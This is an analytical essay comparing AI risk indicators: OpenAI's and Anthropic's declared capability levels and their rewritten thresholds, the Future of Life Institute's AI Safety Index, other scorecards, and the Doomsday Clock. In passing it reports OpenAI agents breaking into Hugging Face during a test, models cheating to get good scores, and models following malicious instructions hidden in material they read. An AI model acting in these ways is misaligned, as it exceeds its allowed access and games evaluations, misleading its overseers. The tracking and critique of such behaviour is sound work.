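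This series would make a poor chart. Only OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings contain two steps on the same scale, from High to Critical in just under seven months. The line could not rise further because OpenAI has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating as Astra, and a successor ten times as good at breaking into computers would also have that rating.

### Why a declared level changes

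A declared level can rise because the model is more capable, because the developer can no longer rule out a capability, or because the developer has rewritten the scale. Only the first is a straightforward sign of growing danger, but the headline looks the same in all three cases.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical, and this step does reflect a difference in capability. Astra beat Sol by a wide margin in the tests behind the decision. OpenAI also kept the same definition of Critical between its warning in August and its final rating in September.

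Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4, so it adopted the safeguards without being certain that they were needed, and kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials are too slow to resolve the question. A move to stronger safeguards may therefore mean that models have improved or that the tests have become too easy.

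Anthropic's later definition of CB-2 shows how rewriting a threshold can affect whether a model crosses it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the test to whether the model could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Two weeks later, it reported that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems close to the significant help described in the earlier test. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, because the model was too weak at generating ideas and recovering from serious mistakes to replace most top experts.

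In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and describes the change as another weakening of the policy. "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because one part of the definition became easier to meet: the current version counts weapons comparable to COVID-19, whereas the old one counted only much worse ones. He seems to be right about the part that mattered for Mythos 5. Under the old wording, Anthropic could hardly have avoided declaring the higher level unless it argued that the weapons in question would not be bad enough to count.

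Rewriting a threshold can also move models above it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, though it said that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with one for AI systems in a position to carry out sabotage. Anthropic believes that several of its past models would meet the new threshold, although the models themselves had not changed.

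The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. In February, Anthropic described it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity per researcher, so in April Anthropic specified twice the progress. In its example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each normally triple in a year, so the effective scale of their models grows ninefold. Two years of that growth in a single year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

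In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If AI were doing a large share of the research but other sources of progress had slowed, the overall pace might stay the same and the doubling condition would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. That is sensible as a definition of runaway acceleration, but it means that whether a model reaches the threshold can depend on chip supplies and hiring as well as on what the model can do.

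Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds they wrote for much weaker models. But readers can't follow the trend unless the developer also rates its newest models against the old thresholds. METR did something similar with its time horizons. A developer could do this for its safety framework in a few paragraphs, since it has already collected the evidence.

### Pledges to pause

The original frameworks attached a serious consequence to the levels. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. A declaration therefore implied that the company either had the necessary safeguards or would pause.

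Version 3.0 made the commitment depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and lack strong safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which the public would most want developers to slow down.

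Anthropic argues that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also doubts that any company could meet the strictest requirements without help, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic could have foreseen them just as easily when it made its original pledge in 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI developer worthless.

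Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Developers have continued to pause work despite weaker pledges. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in August 2026, it stopped all internal work on the model except work that met its new security requirements. Earlier, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks best. But outsiders find it much harder to predict a pause that depends on a company's judgement at the time, so they can now infer less from a declared level about what will happen next.

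### A costly announcement by an interested party

A declaration is more believable when it comes with restrictions that cost the developer money and annoy its customers, because a company that only wanted attention could get it more cheaply. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes mistake legitimate work for an attack. Axios (2026) notes in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that this could interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For customers who run Astra through their own software, a flagged action stops the task, and they can't approve the action to continue.

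The announcement also advertises the model, as a high test score does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers with both a Critical rating and a list of the model's achievements. UA.News reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The restrictions on access may add to this product's appeal.

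These incentives make a finding that a model has reached a level easier to trust than a finding that it hasn't. A developer that declares a higher level takes on burdens, even if it gets publicity in return. A developer that places its model just below a threshold avoids some of those burdens, and outsiders can do little to check its reasons. The CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 is the most important example. Part of the evidence for it came from very small trials, including one in which seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet.

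Anthropic admitted alongside that finding that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that a determined and well-resourced government would have a significant chance of bypassing the safeguards on its biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It also added new biology filters to Fable 5 without declaring a new level. The filters improved safety, but they made the declared level a less useful indicator because it stayed the same while the precautions increased.

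### What an auditor or a common scale would change

Developers already allow some outside checks. METR tested Mythos 5 and agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

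Under version 3.0, a fuller review is required only if one of Anthropic's regular risk reports covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has reached the automated-research threshold. So by finding that its models are below that threshold, the company also removes its own obligation to have outsiders check. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even when these conditions aren't met. This is an improvement, although the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

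An independent auditor would be most useful for close calls of this kind. It would need the unpublished test results, the authority to publish its disagreement, and income that didn't depend on pleasing the developers. It could also report how close a model came to the threshold, which is more informative than a yes or no. But an auditor would still have to decide how many systems are "many" and how much help is "significant", and two auditors might disagree, as developers do.

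*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. It draws on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. A common scale would let the public compare different companies' models, and no company could change a threshold two weeks before publishing a borderline result.

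The government would still have to write workable definitions. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult, because its pre-set levels turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Nobody has found an AI equivalent to a nuclear facility's known quantity of radioactive material. The best candidates are probably narrow test results, such as how often a model completes a specified attack on a specified network, with a harder network ready for when models start to succeed every time.

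An unpublished government scale may make models safer, but it can't serve as a public indicator, so publication matters as much as the definitions. The US government already examines powerful models and acts on its own view of the danger. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 while it assessed the model's capabilities, and that it had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. But when the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August 2026, it kept the text private. The framework was still unavailable in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

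### The colour-coded terrorism alert

OpenAI's scale uses the familiar word "Critical", which gives it an advantage over one with levels called CB-1 and CB-2. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government tried an even simpler public scale. The Homeland Security Advisory System used five colours to show the risk of terrorism: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. Television news displayed the colour, airports announced it over loudspeakers, and comedians joked about it. No AI indicator has come close to that level of public recognition.

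The government started at yellow and never went lower. It raised the national level to orange several times, and it used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The national level was therefore always yellow or orange, although the scale had five colours. Officials could seldom reveal the intelligence behind a change, and they usually told people to be vigilant but go about their business. Cities and states had to pay for extra policing each time the colour went up.

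People also came to suspect political motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that other senior officials had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reason was security or politics. The level did not go up. The public could not check whether any particular change was justified, so the suspicion was hard to answer. A review panel in 2009 found widespread indifference to the system and a troubling lack of public confidence in it.

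In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Officials now issue an alert only when they have something to report. They describe the threat as far as they can, advise people what to do, and give the alert an expiry date.

AI developers' declarations have some of the same weaknesses as the colours. The public can't see most of the evidence, and no developer in this series has moved a model back down. Ordinary people also can't do anything in response to a Critical rating, and it must puzzle them that a company would release a product it had rated Critical. One advantage of the declarations is that each level commits the developer to particular safeguards, at least until the developer changes its policy.

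The format of the newer terrorism alerts would suit AI declarations well. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it could have named the kinds of systems most at risk, told the people who run them what to fix first, and set a date for reviewing the rating. A hospital's IT department could act on that information. Such a notice would be harder to chart than a single word or colour, so a developer would probably need to publish a simple rating as well.

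## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade leading AI developers on their safety practices, and publishes the grades, from A+ to F, in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI's Critical rating, by contrast, is one the company gives its own models. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, published in July, Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral each got an F.

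### How a grade is made

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence about nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators grouped into six domains. They choose the companies mainly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models and include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Best grade, Summer 2026 |
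|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, outside testing | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies and treats risks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more powerful AI | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
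| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, incident reporting, lobbying | B+ (Anthropic) |

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as technical reports, research papers and news stories. In April 2026 the staff also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it to seven reviewers, all from universities or non-profits. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

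Meta's D+ for governance shows how much that discretion matters. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising the company, and had suppressed dissent in other ways. A reviewer who cared most about the written policy would have given Meta a higher grade than one who cared most about how Meta treats its critics.

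The institute converts letter grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally, although one has ten indicators and others have four.

Because the index weights its six domains equally, a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 20/6, or 3.33 points, which is a B+. It would get that grade even though it had no plan for controlling the systems the institute worries about most.

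### The scores since 2024

The institute has published four editions. Anthropic has come first in all of them.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
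| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest. The previous winter edition came out on 2 December 2025, so another may appear soon.

The leading companies improved over the first three editions and then stopped. Between the two latest editions, seven of the eight companies graded in both lost points, and only Meta gained. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31 points, just above the 2.30 boundary between C and C+. Its score then fell by only 0.03, which was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C.

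A change that small is almost certainly within the margin of error. The institute does not publish how much its reviewers disagree, but as a rough assumption, suppose that four reviewers graded each domain and that a typical grade was two steps, or 0.7 points, from the average. The overall score, based on 24 grades, would then have a standard error of 0.7/√24, or 0.14, which is nearly five times OpenAI's fall. If there were four reviewers, raising just two of OpenAI's 24 grades by one step would have kept it at C+.

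The panel and the indicators also changed. Two of the eight winter reviewers left, one new reviewer joined, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on major incidents and military use. Any of these changes could have moved OpenAI's score by 0.03.

The drops of more than half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. xAI, whose score fell, answered the survey in the winter but not in the summer, while Meta, whose score rose, answered only in the summer. Survey participation can't explain every change, because DeepSeek answered neither time and fell furthest. But survey answers provide unpublished evidence, so a company that stops answering may lose points without changing its safety practices.

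### Three fails or one?

Anyone who tries to recalculate the overall scores from the published letters will get the wrong answer. Anthropic's six domain grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. They give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

but the published score is 2.66. OpenAI's letters average 2.10, against a published 2.28. The same thing happens for all nine companies, and always in the same direction.

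The gap probably arises because the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds each one down to a letter for display. Under that rule, a B- covers everything from 2.7 up to, but not including, 3.0. Anthropic's letters would fit any overall score from 2.55 to about 2.90, and OpenAI's would fit any from 2.10 to about 2.45. Rounding to the nearest letter is an unlikely explanation, because all six of OpenAI's domain scores would have to be at the very top of their ranges to produce its overall score of 2.28. The reviewers' weightings can't explain the gap either, because they affect the domain scores before the institute averages them.

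The overall letter grades also seem to be rounded down. Anthropic scored 2.66 and got a C+ (2.3), although its score was much closer to a B- (2.7). Rounding down fits all nine overall grades in the summer edition and all eight in the winter one.

Both of the edition's most quotable results, that three companies failed and that none got better than a C+, depend on rounding down. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would still have a C+, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is a legitimate rule, and many schools require a student to reach the boundary for a grade.

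The institute reports some grades inconsistently. Its web page for the summer edition and the full report both say that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. That is literally true, but it suggests that some company got a C-. The right figure is D+, the highest grade in the two-page summary's table and in all of the full report's grade tables, which give it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The full report also describes OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C+ in one paragraph and as a C in its tables.

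### How grades can rise while danger rises

The index measures what companies do about safety and what they disclose, not how dangerous their models are. A company can take more precautions than its competitors and still pose a greater danger if its models can do far more damage. Mistral came last partly because it has published no safety framework, but nobody has suggested that its models could break into a hardened network as OpenAI's can.

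Anthropic's and OpenAI's existential safety grades both rose from D to D+ between the winter and summer editions. Yet in the summer edition, several reviewers described the two companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI, at the risk of losing control for good. Both had also weakened their pledges to pause. The reviewers found that neither company had an explicit strategy for controlling such systems, and placed them above the rest only for their research and their support for outside researchers. A company can therefore earn a better grade by publishing more research on control, even if it is speeding up its work on the systems that need controlling. The rise may have been tiny, since with rounding down a score of 1.29 is a D and 1.30 is a D+, but it would still mislead anyone using the grade to judge danger.

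The Current Harms domain has a similar problem, despite its name. The summer edition describes a sharp escalation in real-world harm, citing lawsuits over suicides and the use of AI in the US campaign against Iran. Yet Current Harms grades rose for four of the eight companies graded in both editions and fell for two. Seven of the domain's nine indicators cover benchmark results and technical protections such as watermarks, so a company that improves on those can raise its grade while more people are getting hurt. The institute acknowledges that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm.

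Anthropic got the best grade for Current Harms, up from a C+ to a B-. The reviewers also criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls this the contradiction at the heart of the index. About 120 girls died in the strike, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the company's system had been used. The reported link is far from proof that Anthropic's model contributed to the deaths, but the B- does not establish that the company was doing little harm.

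A biannual index also misses a lot. Reviewers credited OpenAI with the broadest risk assessment of any company, and later that month its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The panel's written comments were more useful here than the C+ grade. The panel noted that OpenAI's outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left that period largely unexamined. The break-in happened during an evaluation rather than ordinary internal use, but the comment at least drew attention to what models do before release.

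No one has tested whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm for a given amount of use and capability. The index covers only nine companies and has had four editions, so collecting enough data would take years.

### Other company scorecards

In the narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

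Changes to the index may explain some of that fall. In 2025 the researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding a company with a low score, such as xAI with 14, lowers the average even if every other company discloses as much as before.

The same would happen to an average of the AI Safety Index. The mean score of all the companies in each edition fell from 1.56 in the winter to 1.27 in the summer. Without Mistral, which was new, the summer mean is 1.39, so adding one weak company accounts for more than two-fifths of the apparent decline.

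IBM leads the transparency index with 95 points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are in the middle. The AI Safety Index does not grade IBM. The transparency index is easier to repeat, because a second team can check whether a company has published something without judging its quality. It is also clear that the transparency index does not measure how safe a model is, since a company could disclose everything about a dangerous model and get full marks.

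Two newer scorecards test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index in December. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker the same month, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents.

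iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of Gray Swan's results. When models had a chance to get a good score by cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. There Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, giving in 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

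These results agree with the AI Safety Index about OpenAI and Anthropic, which is mild evidence that the grades are related to how models behave. They fit much less well for Google DeepMind, which got a C although one of its models had one of the best results and another had one of the worst. The separate figures are more useful than a company grade for someone choosing a model. But they don't show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model or listen to an employee who warned of a danger, which the AI Safety Index is at least meant to assess.

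### Named experts and an interested publisher

The method has several strengths. The institute names its reviewers and publishes its definitions, the evidence the panel saw, and the companies' survey answers, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can read the same material. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The reviewers are volunteers, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest.

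A second team could therefore collect the evidence again fairly well, but it couldn't check the grading because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with. The institute could still publish the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest in each domain, so that readers could see whether a C meant the reviewers all agreed or were split between B and D.

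The reviewers sometimes disagreed, for example about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. In such cases, the grade mostly reflects a lack of published evidence.

Grading on published information may be harder on Chinese companies. The institute says they tend to follow binding rules and official standards, while American companies more often publish voluntary commitments. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and lets them decide how much to allow for the difference. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks shows that the company has not published one, but is weaker evidence of what it does in private.

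The publisher's interests are a bigger obstacle to the index's credibility. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in the United States. Low grades support its case. In the press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the results to argue that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

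Two indicators come close to rewarding agreement with the publisher. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. An A instead of an F on both would then add 0.13 points, more than six times what OpenAI needed to keep its C+.

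The two indicators seem to have had little influence on grades. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D for Information Sharing. Dropping them would lose the institute very little and would remove an easy objection to the index.

Some critics think the index is too lenient. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic in November 2026, the day before it first sold shares to the public. The statement, which the centre led, accuses Anthropic of cultivating an image of responsibility while racing towards superintelligence and watering down its commitments. The centre also argues that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund so much of their work. The index's panel was willing to criticise Anthropic. But Anthropic's first place among nine companies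 is useful publicity even with a C+, and one of the institute's reviewers warned about companies presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

The companies have said little publicly about their grades. Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that the index did not take account of all the company's safety work. The institute largely concedes this, since it relies on what companies disclose and can't tell poor safety from poor transparency. When Reuters asked xAI about the winter edition, it got an apparently automated reply that accused the media of lying.

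The companies' actions are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary says the index aims to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and there are some signs that it does. The winter edition advised Meta to answer the survey, and Meta had done so by the summer. It also noted Anthropic's promise to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic then published it. Other pressures may explain both changes. The winter edition's more demanding advice had less effect. It advised OpenAI to lobby less against state safety laws, and in the summer reviewers criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions on those laws and its connection to a political fund. Companies' grades will improve faster than their safety if they respond mainly to the easier recommendations.

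### A school report in the news

The school-report format is easy to understand because readers already know that an F is bad and that a B is better than a C. Each edition also ranks famous companies, so there is always a winner and a loser. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, called the winter edition a report card that tech companies would not want to "stick on the fridge". The institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and Reuters among the outlets that covered it. That is impressive coverage for a document that deals with details such as whistleblowing policies, but a publisher's list of its own coverage doesn't show how many people noticed or remembered the grades.

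Headlines about the index often left out the letter grades. Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, led with a comparison to food safety rules, and Axios led with the retreat from safety pledges. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) and Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) put the finding in words. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) did use the grades. This is a small selection, but it suggests that journalists more often use the grades to introduce the story than as its main point.

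One reason may be that the top grade hardly changes, which gives newspapers little to report. Anthropic has had a C+ in three editions running, while its models have become far more capable. The panel did not mean the grade to be reassuring, and one reviewer judged Anthropic's plan for preventing a loss of control "entirely inadequate". Readers may still find it reassuring, because a C+ at school is a pass.

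The format also encourages people to think that the grades measure danger. The Independent, for example, headlined its article about this ranking of company practices *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. The mistake is understandable, because a product's "safety" normally describes how likely it is to hurt someone. A title such as "AI Company Precautions Index" would describe the contents more accurately and avoid confusion with the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which has nearly the same name but measures something different.

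## The Doomsday Clock and what it says about AI

The Doomsday Clock is a much cruder measure than the AI Safety Index, because it reduces a board's view of every man-made danger to civilisation to a single time. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI was one of the board's reasons, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

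### Who moves the hands

*The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' timeline of the settings, traces the clock to a magazine cover. Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945, and it grew from a newsletter into a magazine in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the magazine's first cover and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye".

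The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. He decided every move until he died in 1973, when the magazine's board of directors took over. Today the Science and Security Board, a group of 18 experts chaired by the physicist Daniel Holz, sets the time, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. They consult a second board, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce the time each January. They agree on the time by discussing what has happened, without using a formula.

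| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None (the artist's choice) |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-collapse of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
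| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, AI, the rise of autocracies |

The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves up to the early 2020s, 16 towards midnight and eight away. All three moves since then have been towards midnight. The last move away was in 2010.

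The clock's timeline includes one serious miss, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Rabinowitch had moved the hands back to seven minutes to midnight in 1960, because the superpowers seemed keener to avoid a direct confrontation, and they were still there during the crisis. In 1963 he moved them further from midnight. Anyone using the clock as a leading indicator of nuclear war would have gone into the crisis reassured. The present board says it focuses on long-term trends, which is a reasonable aim, but it means a danger can arise and pass between two settings.

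AI can change significantly between settings of the clock. The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating both came after the January setting, and in late September the clock still stood at 85 seconds to midnight.

### How AI's place in the statements grew

For its first 60 years the clock was about nuclear weapons. In 2007 the board also began to consider climate change and new technologies, especially those in the life sciences.

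AI was at first a minor item in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock statements. *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016) mentions it in part of one sentence, as a technology that could create global risks "particularly for use in robotic weapons". In *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the Bulletin's board wrote that machines able to act on their own could threaten all of humanity in the coming decades. The board singled out weapons that select whom to kill on their own, but described the threat from new technologies as limited for the time being.

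The Bulletin's short summaries of its clock settings from 2018 to 2023 mention disinformation several times but never mention AI, though summaries leave a lot out. By 2025, the board was treating AI as a present danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) said that rapid advances in AI had already increased the risk that terrorists or countries would become able to design new biological weapons.

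In September 2026 the board's chair, Holz, went further, calling AI an extremely urgent threat and comparing it to the power of the atom, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of an American report.

### The 2026 statement

The main statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), devotes one paragraph to AI and mentions it in one sentence of the passage on biology and in two of the four recommendations. A companion page, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives more detail on four concerns.

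The first is nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise on the decision. The board replies that relying too heavily on a system nobody can see inside would be dangerous even with a human in charge. A study published the following month gives this worry some support. Kenneth Payne of King's College London put leading AI models into simulated nuclear crises, and the Swiss business school IMD (2026) reports that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. But the models made the decisions themselves, which Strategic Command says it won't allow.

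The board also worries that AI could help someone design a pathogen against which people have no defence, though it reports only that some researchers are concerned. It is more definite about disinformation, arguing that faked videos and automated propaganda make it harder for societies to deal with any of the other threats. One of its examples is an AI-generated video, shared by President Trump, that announced a fictitious medical treatment.

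Its last concern is regulation. Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, and the European Union was under pressure to delay parts of its AI Act. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, so the board was right to worry about a delay.

Most of the case for 85 seconds to midnight concerns threats other than AI. The main statement has roughly 320 words on nuclear weapons, 205 on climate change, 190 on biology apart from AI, and 160 on AI. The nuclear passage describes three conflicts involving nuclear powers, a growing arms race, and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons. The biology passage begins with mirror life, meaning hypothetical cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might spread unchecked through every ecosystem. The most immediate problem the passage describes is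 the decline of American public health agencies.

The board's passage on climate change cites measurements, including carbon dioxide at 150% of its preindustrial level and more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe. Its passage on AI cites no incident count, test result, developer's risk level or other measurement. The board discusses the risk that people will misuse AI or trust it too much, but not the risk that AI systems will escape human control, which is what many people mean by an AI catastrophe.

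### Why AI has no seconds of its own

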